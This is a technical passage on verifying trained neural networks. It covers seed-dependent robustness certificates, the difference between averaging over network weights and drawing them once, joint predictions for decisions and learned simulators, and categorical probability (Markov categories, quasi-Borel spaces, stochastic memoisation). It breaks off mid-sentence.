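The spread on the digits is much too large to come from the choice of test images. Ten networks give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, but a standard 95 percent interval around the estimate of 28.9 still has a lower end of about 20. On the Mars photographs, where accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.198 points, the spread at the smaller values of ε is not much larger than chance might produce, and only the spread at ε = 0.0009 is clearly larger.

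Le and Cao describe the variation in certificates as hundreds of times larger than the variation in accuracy. Their method exaggerates this difference because they stopped each run when its test accuracy reached 99.4 percent for digits or 84 percent for Mars, which kept the accuracies close together. Some networks may also have trained for longer than others, which could have affected their robustness.

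The digit networks were also measured at ε = 0.007, where the number of certificates changes fastest. Between ε = 0.006 and ε = 0.008, the average share falls by 59 percentage points, or about 30 points for each 0.001. A standard deviation of 28.9 points therefore corresponds to a difference of only about 0.001 in the size of change the networks can withstand, or roughly a seventh of 0.007. This variation doesn't mean that the networks behave very differently, but it has practical consequences, because a safety rule that requires a certificate at exactly 0.007 would accept some of them and reject others.

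An image can lack a certificate because the verifier found a counterexample or because it ran out of time. Le and Cao count the proofs but don't separate these two cases, so some networks with fewer proofs may be just as robust as the others but harder to analyse. They set a five-minute limit because the same verifier solved few additional problems after that point in the 2025 competition, but the competition's problems involved other networks.

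It is also unclear how far the result extends to networks designed for verification. Le and Cao used an ordinary training loss and don't mention any special training for robustness. Jia and Rinard's digit network, which did have such training, was provably robust on 94.63 percent of test images at ε = 0.1. That ε is more than ten times the values in the table, although the two papers may scale their pixels differently. Le and Cao compare their standard deviations with the improvements reported in 11 papers on certified robustness, and conclude that many of the improvements are unconvincing. They are right that such papers should report results from several seeds, but the comparison would have been fairer if they had measured the variation under those papers' training methods.

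### Choosing the seed with the most certificates

A manufacturer who needs one network could train ten and ship the one with the most certificates. Le and Cao object that this treats the seed as a setting to tune after testing, and that the advantage may disappear on new images. They add that if a different seed can improve the result so much, there is little reason to believe the network has learned the structure of the task.

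If the verifier proves that the chosen network is robust around 95 of 100 test images, all 95 proofs remain valid however the manufacturer chose the network. But choosing the network with the highest score can make 95 percent too high an estimate for other images, since the test images may happen to be easy for that network.

Le and Cao tested for this by splitting the 100 images into halves. On the digits, networks with many certificates in one half also had many in the other, so choosing the best seed would have brought a real advantage. Jordan found the opposite for accuracy, where lucky seeds kept almost none of their lead. For Mars at ε = 0.0006 the correlation was 0.311, but with ten networks the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.8. The Mars results therefore don't show the manufacturer whether choosing the best seed helps.

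More seriously, each certificate covers only the small region around one image, so each new photograph needs another run of the verifier. A five-minute wait may be acceptable for a medical scan, but not for a vehicle approaching an obstacle. Testing 100 images gives the share of new images that would receive a certificate only to within about 10 percentage points, even for a network chosen in advance.

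Certificates also don't carry over automatically when the manufacturer retrains, because the verifier's calculation uses the old weights and its result doesn't cover the new ones. If the old network had certificates for 80 of the 100 images and its replacement has them for 40, at least 40 of the images that had certificates no longer do.

By the margin inequality, a proof carries over to a new network if m is greater than 2δ, where δ is now the largest difference between the old and new networks' scores in the region. The new network then gives the same label throughout the region. δ is usually very small after rounding but can be large after retraining. Summers and Dinneen's networks disagreed on about 10 percent of test images from one run to the next, and wherever two networks give different labels, 2δ must be at least m. Proving that δ is small also requires analyzing both networks, which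 may be no easier than certifying the new one from scratch. Guarantees that cover many possible networks at once need other methods.

### Knowing the function and knowing what it stands for

If the manufacturer fixes the environment and never retrains the camera network, the frozen network computes one function from images to reports. The braking proof, however, used a table with the road as its input, while the network's input is an image, which also depends on the weather, the lighting and the camera. The probability of 0.90 that the network reports a blocked road correctly therefore depends on the camera and the weather as well as the network.

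Suppose two networks come from the same pipeline and differ only in the seed. Network A detects 90 percent of blocked roads in any weather. Network B detects 95 percent in clear weather and 45 percent in fog. If 10 percent of the scenes are foggy, B's overall rate is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.45 = 0.90, the same as A's. The table therefore gives both networks the same entry for a blocked road, and with the same controller the vehicle brakes with probability 0.865 with either network.

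In a region where half the scenes are foggy, A's entry is still 0.90, but B's falls to 0.70. The vehicle with network B then brakes with probability 0.95 × 0.70 + 0.10 × 0.30 = 0.695. Both files still compute the same functions as before because their weights have not changed, and the seed determined which of the two functions the manufacturer received.

A local robustness certificate doesn't settle this either. It proves that the network gives x′ the same label as x, but that label may be wrong. A network that reports "clear" for every image is perfectly robust. The certified regions can also be very small. Kaulen and colleagues describe a set of competition problems about indoor cameras in which a typical movement is a shift of a hundredth of a millimetre or a rotation of 0.00025 degrees. Proofs about such movements can't show whether the network recognises an object from the other side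 of the room.

A stronger property would be that the network reports "blocked" for every image of a blocked road. A verifier cannot check this without an exact definition of which pixel arrays are images of a blocked road, and people use trained networks partly because they lack such a definition.

The problem is easier when engineers can describe the relevant part of the world with equations. Cersyve, another set of problems in the 2025 competition, covers nine control tasks in which two to six numbers describe the state of the system. It combines the equations of motion, the controller and a network that marks states as safe into one larger network. The verifier must then show, for every state within given bounds, that the states marked safe satisfy the safety constraints and that the system cannot move from a state marked safe to one that isn't.

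If the verifier succeeds, the seed doesn't matter to that safety claim, because any network with the certificate satisfies it. Whether the claim holds for the physical system depends on how accurately the equations describe it. If the real brakes respond more slowly than the equations predict, the claim may be false of the vehicle even though the theorem is still true of the model.

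## One stochastic map or a distribution over maps

The owner of a finished weight file can test it. A regulator approving a pipeline, or an engineer designing a controller before the network exists, must instead work with a weight distribution, which gives the probability of each set of weights that training might return. There are two ways to turn a weight distribution into a component that a proof can use. Both give the same probabilities for any single query, but they can give very different ones for a system that uses the network more than once.

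### Averaging at each input or drawing the weights once

Write p(w) for the weight distribution and f(y | x, w) for the probability that the network with weights w gives output y on input x. The averaged map is the single stochastic map

f̄(y | x) = Σ_w p(w) · f(y | x, w)

It composes with other boxes like any stochastic map. Using it several times amounts to drawing new weights for every query.

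The alternative is a distribution over maps. Someone draws w once from p(w), and the resulting network answers every query. For one query this gives the same probabilities as the averaged map, because the formula above already describes drawing w and running the network once. The difference appears in joint predictions, which give the probability of several outputs together. For inputs x₁ and x₂, the joint predictions are

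weights kept: Σ_w p(w) · f(y₁ | x₁, w) · f(y₂ | x₂, w)

weights redrawn: f̄(y₁ | x₁) · f̄(y₂ | x₂)

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves the covariance between f(y₁ | x₁, w) and f(y₂ | x₂, w) across networks. It is positive when the networks that tend to give y₁ on the first input also tend to give y₂ on the second.

Suppose a training pipeline returns network A, which detects obstacles in fog, for 70 percent of seeds, and network B, which doesn't, for the rest. Whether we treat the pipeline as one stochastic map or as a distribution over maps, the probability of detecting the obstacle in one foggy scene is 0.7. For two foggy scenes, the probability of detecting both obstacles is 0.7 under a distribution over maps, which keeps the same weights for both scenes, and 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 under a stochastic map, which redraws the weights for each scene.

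The averaged map also describes a different pipeline, in which every network detects each foggy obstacle with probability 0.7, independently of the others. We can calculate the averaged map from the distribution over maps, but we can't recover the distribution from the average.

A manufacturer that installs the same trained network in 1,000 vehicles makes a single draw for the whole fleet. If all the vehicles then meet fog, there is a 70 percent chance that they all detect their obstacles and a 30 percent chance that none does. If the manufacturer instead trains a separate network for each vehicle, the expected number of failures is still 300, but the actual number will rarely differ from that by more than 45.

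### Uncertainty about the weights and randomness in the outcome

*Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Chua, Calandra and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty about a system. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the system, such as noise in its sensors. Epistemic uncertainty is about which function governs the system, and comes from a lack of data.

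Engineers who study structural safety use a more practical distinction. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, call an uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it by collecting data or improving the model, and aleatory if not. The two often occur together. *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis* gives the example of wind on a building. The wind is random, but engineers estimate its distribution from limited records, so the estimate is also uncertain.

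An example with two coins from *The Neural Testbed* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) shows why the distinction matters. One coin is fair. The other always lands on the same side, which is equally likely to be heads or tails. The probability of heads on the first toss is ½ for both coins, but the probability of two heads in two tosses is ¼ for the fair coin and ½ for the other. One toss of the second coin removes all uncertainty about later tosses, while tossing the fair coin gives no information about its next toss.

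For a numerical output Y, the law of total variance separates the two kinds:

Var(Y | x) = E_w[Var(Y | x, w)] + Var_w(E[Y | x, w])

The first term is the average randomness within a network, and the second is the disagreement between the networks' mean outputs. If heads counts as 1 and tails as 0, the first term is 0.25 and the second is 0 for the fair coin, and these values are swapped for the other coin. The averaged map gives only the sum, which is 0.25 for both coins, so the two terms can't be recovered from it.

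Chua and colleagues say that epistemic uncertainty should vanish with unlimited data. For an underspecified pipeline, this is true only if the data can be used to distinguish between the candidate functions, and more colour-matched digits would not help with that. Uncertainty about which network the seed produced is easier to remove, because the manufacturer can test the trained network in fog.

### Ten steps with the same networks

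Suppose a network moves a marker along a line, starting at 0. Half the networks the pipeline could return always move it by +1, and the other half always move it by −1. The averaged map moves it by +1 or −1, each with probability ½.

| After ten steps | Weights kept | Weights redrawn |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of being at +10 | 1/2 | 1/1024 |
| Probability of being at 0 | 0 | 252/1024 |
| Standard deviation of the position | 10 | 3.2 |

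If there is a cliff at +10, the averaged map understates the probability of reaching it by a factor of 512. Under the averaged map, the marker is also most likely to finish at 0, although no network from the pipeline would leave it there. The two treatments give different distributions for the position after just two steps, because that position depends on two queries.

In a second example, half the networks never fail and the other half fail with probability 0.2 at each step. The averaged map fails with probability 0.1 at each step. The probability of at least one failure in ten steps is then

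weights kept: ½ · 0 + ½ · (1 − 0.8¹⁰) ≈ 0.446

weights redrawn: 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.651

This time the averaged map overstates the danger. Redrawing the weights eventually exposes every path to the unreliable networks, but half of the real systems never contain one.

Jensen's inequality shows that this is no accident of the numbers. Let q be the probability that a given network gets through one step without failing, and let q̄ be its average over networks. The curve qⁿ bends upwards, so it lies on or above its tangent at q̄:

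qⁿ ≥ q̄ⁿ + n · q̄ⁿ⁻¹ · (q − q̄)

Averaging both sides over the networks removes the last term, because q − q̄ averages to zero. This leaves E[qⁿ] ≥ q̄ⁿ, and therefore

1 − E[qⁿ] ≤ 1 − q̄ⁿ

The left side is the probability of at least one failure with the weights kept, and the right side is the same probability with the weights redrawn. For n ≥ 2, the two sides are equal only if all the networks are equally reliable.

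An engineer could therefore use the averaged map as a cautious estimate of risk for a system that a single failure destroys, but only if each network's failure probability stays the same from step to step. Suppose instead that half the networks always fail at step 1 and only there, and the other half at step 2 and only there. Every network fails within two steps, but the averaged map gives a failure probability of only 1 − ½ × ½ = 0.75.

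The direction also depends on how many failures it takes to cause harm. Suppose that a vehicle checks for an obstacle three times and crashes only if the network fails every time. With the same unreliable and perfect networks, the probability of three failures is ½ × 0.2³ = 0.004 with the weights kept and 0.1³ = 0.001 with the weights redrawn for each check. Jensen's inequality again explains this, with the failure probability in place of q. The averaged map therefore exaggerates how much repeated checks improve safety.

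Keeping the weights also lets past behaviour count as evidence. After nine steps without a failure, the probability that the network is one of the unreliable ones falls from 0.5 to about 0.12, so the probability of failure at the tenth step is about 0.024. The averaged map still gives 0.1, no matter how many steps the network completes without failing.

### The same choice in learned simulators

Programs that plan by simulation face this choice at every step. In model-based reinforcement learning, a program learns to predict how its surroundings respond to its actions, then uses the predictions to choose actions that bring high rewards. Chua and colleagues built such a program, PETS, and tested it on four simulated control tasks, such as making a two-legged robot run. PETS trains five networks on different random resamples of the same data. Each network takes the current state and an action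 and returns a probability distribution over the next state.

PETS evaluates a plan by simulating its effects on 20 copies of the state, called particles. Chua and colleagues define two versions of this procedure. In TS1, PETS picks one of the five networks at random for each particle at every step. In TS∞, each particle keeps the same network throughout. TS1 therefore samples from the averaged map, and TS∞ from a distribution over maps. Chua and colleagues point out that TS∞ matches the assumption that the system's true rules don't change over time. TS∞ also lets PETS separate the two kinds of uncertainty by comparing the spread among particles that share a network with the differences between the networks' averages.

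In their experiments, though, the method of simulating the future mattered less than the choice of model. Networks that returned distributions did better than networks that returned single predictions, while more elaborate ways of propagating uncertainty seemed to help only slightly. This is probably partly because PETS carries out only the first action of each plan, then observes the real state and plans again, which limits the effect of errors late in a simulated path. The result is weaker evidence about safety proofs, where the calculation isn't corrected partway through.

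Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues (2025), in *On Rollouts in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, report that most recent programs of this kind redraw the network at each step, and argue that this makes simulated paths too variable. Hewing, Arcari and colleagues (2019), in *On Simulation and Trajectory Prediction with Gaussian Process Dynamics*, had argued that redrawing makes predictions too narrow. Both are right, because they compare the simulated paths with different things. One of Hewing and colleagues' examples makes this clear:

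x_{k+1} = 0.95 · x_k + θ + w_k

Here w_k is fresh noise with variance 1, and θ is an unknown constant. Suppose that the uncertainty about θ also has variance 1 and that the starting state is known. The variance after ten steps is then:

| How θ behaves | Variance due to noise | Variance due to θ | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant and known | 6.6 | 0 | 2.6 |
| Redrawn at each step | 6.6 | 6.6 | 3.6 |
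| Constant but unknown | 6.6 | 64.4 | 8.4 |

Frauenknecht and colleagues criticize redrawing because it gives a wider spread than any one real system would show over repeated runs. Hewing and colleagues criticize it because the spread is much narrower than our actual uncertainty about where the system will be. The first row provides realistic data for a program to practice on, and the last provides a safety margin for an engineer, but the averaged map provides neither.

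Whether the weights are kept or redrawn at each step can decide whether a system looks stable. In a simplified version of another of their examples, each step multiplies the state by either 1.05 or 0.85, depending on the network, and both kinds of network are equally common. If the weights are kept, half the systems grow without limit and are about 130 times further from zero after 100 steps than at the start. If the weights are redrawn at each step, a typical path shrinks to 0.3 percent of its starting value over the same period, and the chance that a path ends further from zero than it began is below one in a million.

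Frauenknecht and colleagues' method, Infoprop, estimates how much of each prediction's spread comes from disagreement between the networks and removes that part. It also adds up the resulting uncertainty along the path and stops the simulation when the total is too high. The method assumes that the networks' average prediction is close to the truth. In the example with the marker, the average of +1 and −1 is 0, a movement that no network predicts, so the stopping rule is essential.

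Infoprop has since become part of other systems, including the one in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026). *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) also ends a simulated path early when uncertainty is high, which it measures partly by how much five output layers of a single model disagree. These rules can miss errors that all the networks share, such as the digit networks' reliance on colour.

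*Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (Alet, Price and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind weather model that combines both treatments. The model uses four separately trained networks to produce 15-day forecasts in six-hour steps. Each of the 56 forecasts in a set uses the same network for all 60 steps, which represents uncertainty about the model. At every step, the program also draws 32 new random numbers that slightly alter the network's weights. These represent randomness in the weather itself, or at least in the parts of it that the data don't record. Random weights can represent either kind of uncertainty, and whether to redraw them at each step depends on whether they stand for something that changes from step to step or something that persists.

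Their model also shows that joint predictions matter within a single step. The training score is calculated separately at each location, so a forecast of one storm covering a whole region scores the same as a forecast of scattered showers with the same probability of rain at each place. The score therefore doesn't determine the joint prediction. Alet and colleagues nevertheless found realistic spatial patterns, which they attribute to the architecture, in which the same few random numbers affect the entire globe.

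### Why decisions need joint predictions

*From Predictions to Decisions* (Wen, Osband and colleagues, 2021) argues that accurate predictions for each input separately are not enough for many decisions. In one example, a website recommends two films to a new user, and the goal is for the user to enjoy at least one. The user is equally likely to be either of two types.

| Film | Enjoyed by type 1 | Enjoyed by type 2 | Average |
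|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.62 |

A site that works from the averages picks films 3 and 4. If the films were independent, this pair would succeed with probability 0.85, compared with 0.75 for films 1 and 2. But the user's type is the same for both films in a pair, just as a network's weights are the same for two queries, so films 1 and 2 succeed almost every time, and films 3 and 4 succeed with probability 0.87.

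Joint predictions matter even more when a decision affects what the decision-maker learns. Suppose a gambler has several slot machines. All but one pay out half the time, and the last pays out either always or never, with equal probability. Predictions for single plays give every machine a ½ probability of paying out, so they provide no reason to prefer the last one. But trying it once reveals which kind it is. A gambler who tries it first, then stays if it pays out and switches if it doesn't, expects 74.75 payouts from 100 plays, compared with 50 for one who never tries it.

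Conversely, Wen and colleagues also prove that an accurate joint prediction limits the loss from a decision. Suppose a decision's reward lies between 0 and 1 and depends on n future outcomes. Let d be the expected KL divergence between the best possible joint prediction of those outcomes and the one the decision-maker uses. Choosing the action that looks best under the prediction used then reduces expected reward by at most √(2d), so a divergence of 0.005 limits the loss to 0.1. When n is 1, the guarantee requires only an accurate prediction of a single outcome, so the argument for joint predictions doesn't apply to decisions that depend on one output.

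Another of their theorems concerns a program that updates its beliefs as data arrive, without storing all the data. Even if its users score it only on its next single prediction, it must retain nearly all the information that the data contain about future outcomes jointly. For example, if the coin that always lands the same way has landed heads once, the correct probability of another head is 1. A program that had recorded only "heads with probability ½" could not work this out.

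Some researchers doubted that joint predictions add much in practice. Wen and colleagues cite a 2021 paper by Wang and colleagues, who found that scores for joint predictions depend almost entirely on scores for single ones. Osband, Wen and colleagues (2022) explain how this can happen in *Evaluating High-Order Predictive Distributions in Deep Learning*. If a bag holds a million coins, each with its own unknown bias, and each of ten tosses uses a coin picked at random, the chance that any coin is picked twice is about 45 in a million. A program that treats all tosses as independent therefore scores almost perfectly, but it would be useless for finding a coin that usually lands heads, because it learns nothing from repeated tosses of the same coin.

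Their remedy is to pick two inputs at random and draw all the test queries from those two. One input would not be enough, because a program that wrongly modeled all coins as sharing the same bias would score perfectly.

*The Neural Testbed* compares seven ways of training networks and expressing their uncertainty, on artificial data with two-dimensional inputs. The KL loss on single predictions was nearly the same for all seven, between 0.122 and 0.130, but on ten predictions at once it ranged from 0.947 to 1.375. In a decision task similar to the slot machines, performance correlated strongly with the quality of joint predictions but not significantly with the quality of single predictions. The data came from small random networks much like the ones being tested, but Osband and colleagues found the same pattern on real datasets in their 2022 paper.

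Good joint predictions require a weight distribution that puts the right probability on each function, as well as keeping the same weights across queries. A standard ensemble of separately trained networks had a loss of 1.356 on ten predictions, barely better than the 1.367 of a single network. If every network in the ensemble makes the same mistake, using one of them for all ten queries repeats it.

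### When one stochastic map is enough

The averaged map is exact if the system queries the network only once or draws fresh weights for each query. It also gives the right expected number of errors over any fixed list of inputs, because the expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations, whether or not the errors are independent. A company can use the averaged map to find how many letters a network will misread per year on average, but it needs the distribution over maps to find how likely a very bad year is. If earlier outputs affect later inputs, the averaged map can get even the expected number of errors wrong.

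For repeated queries, the averaged map is a good approximation if errors on different inputs are nearly independent across training runs. Jordan found near-independence after long training, but only for pairs of different photographs. A deterministic network gives the same answer whenever it is given the same photograph. For the image that 36.2 percent of his networks labelled correctly, the probability of two correct answers is therefore 36.2 percent, while the averaged map gives 0.362² = 13.1 percent.

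Inputs that are almost identical cause almost the same error, as Hewing and colleagues' work makes precise. They use Gaussian processes, which are probability distributions over functions in which the values at any set of inputs have a joint normal distribution. In a common version, the correlation between the function's values at x and x′ is

exp(−(x − x′)² / 2ℓ²)

The length scale ℓ controls how far apart two inputs must be before the function's values at them become unrelated. For inputs that are 1 apart, the correlation is 0.995 if ℓ is 10 and practically zero if ℓ is 0.1. Hewing and colleagues use these two length scales to show that models with the same single-step predictions can need opposite treatments. With the short length scale, redrawing the function at each step works well, because noise keeps moving the state to places where the function's value is unrelated to its earlier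 values.

This depends on the noise, however. If successive inputs are only 0.01 apart, the correlation is 0.995 even with the short length scale. Feedback loops often produce such inputs, because many controllers are meant to hold a system steady. The better the controller works, the closer together the network's successive inputs are, and the less accurate the averaged map becomes.

*The Past Does Matter* (Ridderbusch, Ober-Blöbaum and Goulart, 2022) shows that many earlier calculations with Gaussian process models wrongly treated successive states as independent. One correct method samples a whole path and makes each new step consistent with the values already drawn. Hewing and colleagues note that the computation this requires grows with the cube of the number of steps, and *Gaussian processes for dynamics learning in model predictive control* (2025) also warns that sampling becomes difficult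 over long horizons. For a collection of trained networks, the correction takes much less computation, since the program only has to record which network each path is using.

Suppose that a vehicle's camera takes 30 pictures per second as the vehicle approaches an obstacle, and that the pictures from one second are too similar to change any network's answer. Suppose also that half the networks from a pipeline recognise this kind of obstacle and half don't. If the answer for each picture were drawn independently from the averaged map, the probability of missing the obstacle in all 30 pictures would be (½)³⁰, or less than one in a billion. But a vehicle uses the same network for every picture, so the probability that it misses the obstacle in all 30 is ½.

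## Distributions over maps in categorical probability

The averaged map of a component is the same whether the system keeps the weights or redraws them. But the two cases are wired differently in a string diagram, a drawing of boxes and wires that has an exact meaning in a Markov category.

### One weight box or several

We can draw the network as a box f with two input wires, one for the input x and one for the weights w. The weight distribution is a box p with no input, whose output is w. Joining the output of p to the weight wire of f gives the averaged map, a box whose only input is x.

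A system that uses the network twice contains two f boxes, and each of them needs weights. To keep the weights, one draws a single p box and splits its wire, so that the same weights reach both f boxes. To redraw them, one gives each f box its own p box. Writing ∘ for boxes joined in sequence and ⊗ for boxes side by side, the two sources of weights are

weights kept: copy ∘ p

weights redrawn: p ⊗ p

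Discarding either of the two wires leaves p in both cases, so a single query cannot reveal the difference.

Fritz calls a box deterministic if copying its output gives the same result as copying its input and running the box on each copy. Since p has no input to copy, the law for p is copy ∘ p = p ⊗ p. The two ways of supplying weights therefore coincide exactly when p is deterministic. A fair coin fails the test:

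| First wire, second wire | One coin, copied | Two coins |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Heads, tails | 0 | 1/4 |
| Tails, heads | 0 | 1/4 |
| Tails, tails | 1/2 | 1/4 |

For a finite set of possible weights, the probability that both wires carry w is p(w) with one box and p(w)² with two. Only 0 and 1 equal their own squares, so the law holds only if a single w has probability 1. For a normally distributed weight with variance C, the covariance between the two wires is C with one box and 0 with two, so the law requires C to be 0. The distinction remains in Fritz's version without probabilities, which records only which outcomes are possible. If a box can return A or B, copying its output gives the pairs AA and BB, while using two separate boxes also allows AB and BA.

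The copying law compares weights, but users care about outputs. Suppose the same input x goes through both f boxes. The probability of returning y both times then differs between the two diagrams by the variance of f(y | x, w) across networks. If the diagrams agree for every x and y, these variances are all zero, so every network with positive probability computes the same stochastic map. A pipeline that returns only reordered copies of one network meets this condition, even though its weight box fails the copying law.

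### Parametrised maps and shared weights

Kamiya and Welliaveetil (2021), in *A category theory framework for Bayesian learning*, describe a model as a parametrised stochastic map, which consists of a weight space P and a stochastic map that takes weights from P and an input from X, and returns an output in Y. Joining two such maps in sequence produces a map that takes both sets of weights.

This rule makes separate weights the default. Suppose a network moves a marker from x to x + w, where w is +1 or −1. Joining the network to itself gives x + w₁ + w₂, with two weight wires. Attaching a separate p box to each wire draws the two weights independently, as in the averaged-map version of the ten-step example, so the marker can return to its starting point after two steps. To use the same weight in both steps, the engineer must add a reparametrisation, a map from a new weight space into the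 old one. Here it sends w to (w, w), so the combined network computes x + 2w and the marker ends two places from where it started.

Reparametrisations can also express weight symmetries. A map that reorders the hidden units sends each weight list to another list that computes the same function.

### Aumann's obstacle

A wire that carries weights ties a diagram to one architecture. If an engineer replaces a network with a larger one, the wire must carry a longer list of numbers, even if both networks compute the same functions. A wire that carried the function itself would avoid this, but the diagram would then need an evaluation box, which takes a function g and an input x and returns g(x).

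Distributions over functions are easy to define when the sets are finite. For example, there are four functions from two road states to two reports, so a distribution over them is a list of four probabilities. The real numbers are harder because probability theory assigns probabilities only to certain sets of them, called measurable sets. A box is usable only if it is measurable, meaning that for every measurable set of outputs, the inputs that lead to it form a measurable set. Otherwise, the probability of landing in that set of outputs may not exist.

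Robert Aumann proved in 1961 that evaluation fails this requirement for measurable functions from the reals to the reals. *A Convenient Category for Higher-Order Probability Theory* (Heunen, Kammar and colleagues, 2017) restates his result that evaluation is never measurable, whichever sets of functions one declares measurable. One can still arrange for g(3) to have a distribution when g is random, because the input 3 is fixed. The problem arises when evaluation is a box with two input wires, one for the function and one for its input. In a system, the network's input comes from another component, so the diagram needs both wires.

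Computers store numbers in finitely many bits, so this obstacle does not affect any deployed network. It matters to people who want to use "a distribution over all functions" in proofs involving real numbers and normal distributions.

### Finitely many weights or a new kind of space

The simpler solution, which is enough for a proof about one architecture, is to keep the weight wire in the diagram. Culbertson and Sturtz (2013), in *Bayesian Machine Learning via Category Theory*, describe a parametric model as a map from lists of p real numbers to functions. Probability distributions over such lists pose no technical difficulty. Standard networks combine sums, products and simple nonlinear functions, so f(x; w) is jointly measurable in x and w, and every diagram containing both is well defined.

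Heunen and colleagues give the example of a short program that fits a straight line to data. The programmer can replace the random line with a random slope and intercept, and the calculation is much the same. But then every later statement in the program must use the slope and intercept, and switching from lines to curves means rewriting all of those statements.

Their alternative changes what counts as a space. A quasi-Borel space is a set X together with a collection of functions from the real numbers to X. These are the permitted ways of turning a random number into a random element of X. The collection must satisfy three conditions:

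- It contains every constant function.
- If it contains α, it also contains the function that first applies a measurable function to the random number and then applies α.
- If someone cuts the real line into countably many measurable pieces and uses a member of the collection on each piece, the combined function also belongs to the collection.

A probability distribution on X is then a pair (α, μ), where μ is an ordinary distribution on the real numbers. To sample from it, one draws a number r from μ and returns α(r).

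When X is a space of functions, α(r) is a function, and α is permitted if α(r)(x) depends on r and x together in an allowed way. Evaluating a function at an input is then a legitimate box almost by definition. A training pipeline has the same form as α, with r as the seed and α(r) as the trained network.

This doesn't contradict Aumann's theorem, because the space of function-input pairs has more measurable sets in the new setting than in the usual construction, and evaluation can use the extra ones. Heunen and colleagues also prove that the order of two independent random draws makes no difference. A Markov category requires this property, so one can still copy and discard wires as before.

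Little changes for anyone who doesn't need function spaces. *Probabilistic Programming Semantics for Name Generation* (2020) notes that probability theory is the same in both settings for standard Borel spaces, which include finite sets, the real numbers and lists of real numbers. So an engineer's existing calculations with images and weights remain valid. *Quasi-Measurable Spaces* (2021) generalises the construction by allowing sources of randomness other than the real numbers and dropping the third condition. Culbertson and Sturtz instead get function spaces by keeping ordinary measurable spaces and using a special product to pair a function with its input.

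### When two distributions have the same meaning

Different pairs (α, μ) can describe the same random element, so Heunen and colleagues treat two of them as equal if they give every measurable set the same probability. For functions, this removes the effect of weight symmetries. Consider a network with one hidden unit:

f(x; a, b) = a · max(0, bx)

The weights (1, 2) and (2, 1) both compute 2 · max(0, x). A pipeline that always returns (1, 2) and a pipeline that returns each pair half the time have different weight distributions but the same distribution over functions. In a proof about outputs, the two pipelines should have the same meaning. The difference in weight distributions still matters if engineers plan to fine-tune the network.

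Even more cases share the same averaged map. Fritz studies an axiom called randomness pushback, which says that one can build any stochastic map by drawing random numbers and then applying a deterministic function. The axiom holds for finite sets and for Gaussian noise. In these settings, every stochastic map can therefore be written as a distribution over functions, usually in many ways.

The camera network from the braking example reports "blocked" with probability 0.90 on a blocked road and 0.20 on a clear one. Suppose that this table is the average over a population of deterministic cameras. All three of these populations fit:

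| What the camera does | Population 1 | Population 2 | Population 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always reports "blocked" | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| Always reports correctly | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| Always reports the opposite | 0 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Always reports "clear" | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0 |

In each column, the first two rows add up to 0.90, and the first and third add up to 0.20. The averaged map therefore does not determine whether 70 or 80 percent of the cameras are perfect, or whether any of them is always wrong. Heunen and colleagues prove more generally that, for maps with real-valued outputs, the space of stochastic maps is a quotient of the space of random functions. This means that every stochastic map comes from at least one random function, and that random functions with the same average at each input give the same stochastic map.

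### Stochastic memoisation

Programmers who write probabilistic models have a standard way to go in the other direction, from a stochastic map to a random function. Ordinary memoisation stores a function's answers so that the program needn't calculate them again. Stochastic memoisation does this for a function that makes random choices, so the function makes each choice only once. Kaddar and Staton (2023), in *A Model of Stochastic Memoization and Name Generation in Probabilistic Programming*, give a sample run of a function that returns a random number between 0 and 1:

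| Call | f(0) | f(1) | f(0) | f(2) | f(1) | f(3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without memoisation | 0.43 | 0.01 | 0.72 | 0.26 | 0.48 | 0.16 |
| With memoisation | 0.43 | 0.01 | 0.43 | 0.26 | 0.01 | 0.16 |

One use is in clustering, where a program sorts people into an unknown number of groups and gives each group a random attribute, such as support for Brexit. Whenever the program looks up a group's attribute again, it must get the same value.

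Memoisation makes answers to repeated inputs consistent, but it draws the answers to different inputs independently. Memoising the camera's table therefore always gives Population 2 (where the share of perfect cameras is 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.72), even if the real pipeline produces Population 3.

For trained networks, the memoised map lies between the two earlier treatments. Jordan found that errors on different photographs were nearly independent after long training. A memoised map reproduces this, and like a deterministic network, it repeats its answer when given the same photograph again. But it fails for the vehicle camera's 30 nearly identical pictures of one obstacle, because it draws a separate answer for each, as the averaged map does. A correct calculation depends on how answers to similar inputs are related, which the averaged map doesn't record.

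The difficulty of defining memoisation precisely depends on how many inputs are possible. With finitely many inputs, one can draw all the answers in advance. For a countable list of inputs, such as the whole numbers, a standard theorem by Kolmogorov gives the distribution. When the inputs are the real numbers, memoising a coin flip means tossing a separate coin for each one, which Kaddar and Staton call white noise. Ordinary measure theory has a distribution for white noise, but evaluating the sampled function at an input is not a measurable operation. Quasi-Borel spaces allow evaluation but lack the distribution, because no measurable function of a seed and an input behaves like white noise.

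Kaddar and Staton build a model that has both, for a restricted language. The functions it can memoise take "names" as inputs, which a program can create and compare but not otherwise inspect, and they include constant coin flips. A real program fills in its table of answers as calls arrive, whereas their model fills it in immediately, and they prove that the two agree. They also prove that reordering lines of a program doesn't change its meaning as long as the same values flow between the same steps, a property that programs storing values in memory often lack.

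Quasi-Borel spaces lack white noise, but this does not affect trained networks. A network's output is a measurable function of its input and finitely many weights, so a distribution over the weights gives a distribution over functions that quasi-Borel spaces contain.

### Learning by reversing a box

So far the box p has been given. Bayesian learning starts with a prior, which is a weight distribution chosen before seeing the data, and updates it to a posterior. Kamiya and Welliaveetil describe the update as Bayesian inversion. The model sends weights to data, and inverting it gives a stochastic map from data to weights. For finite sets, a prior π₀ and an example z give

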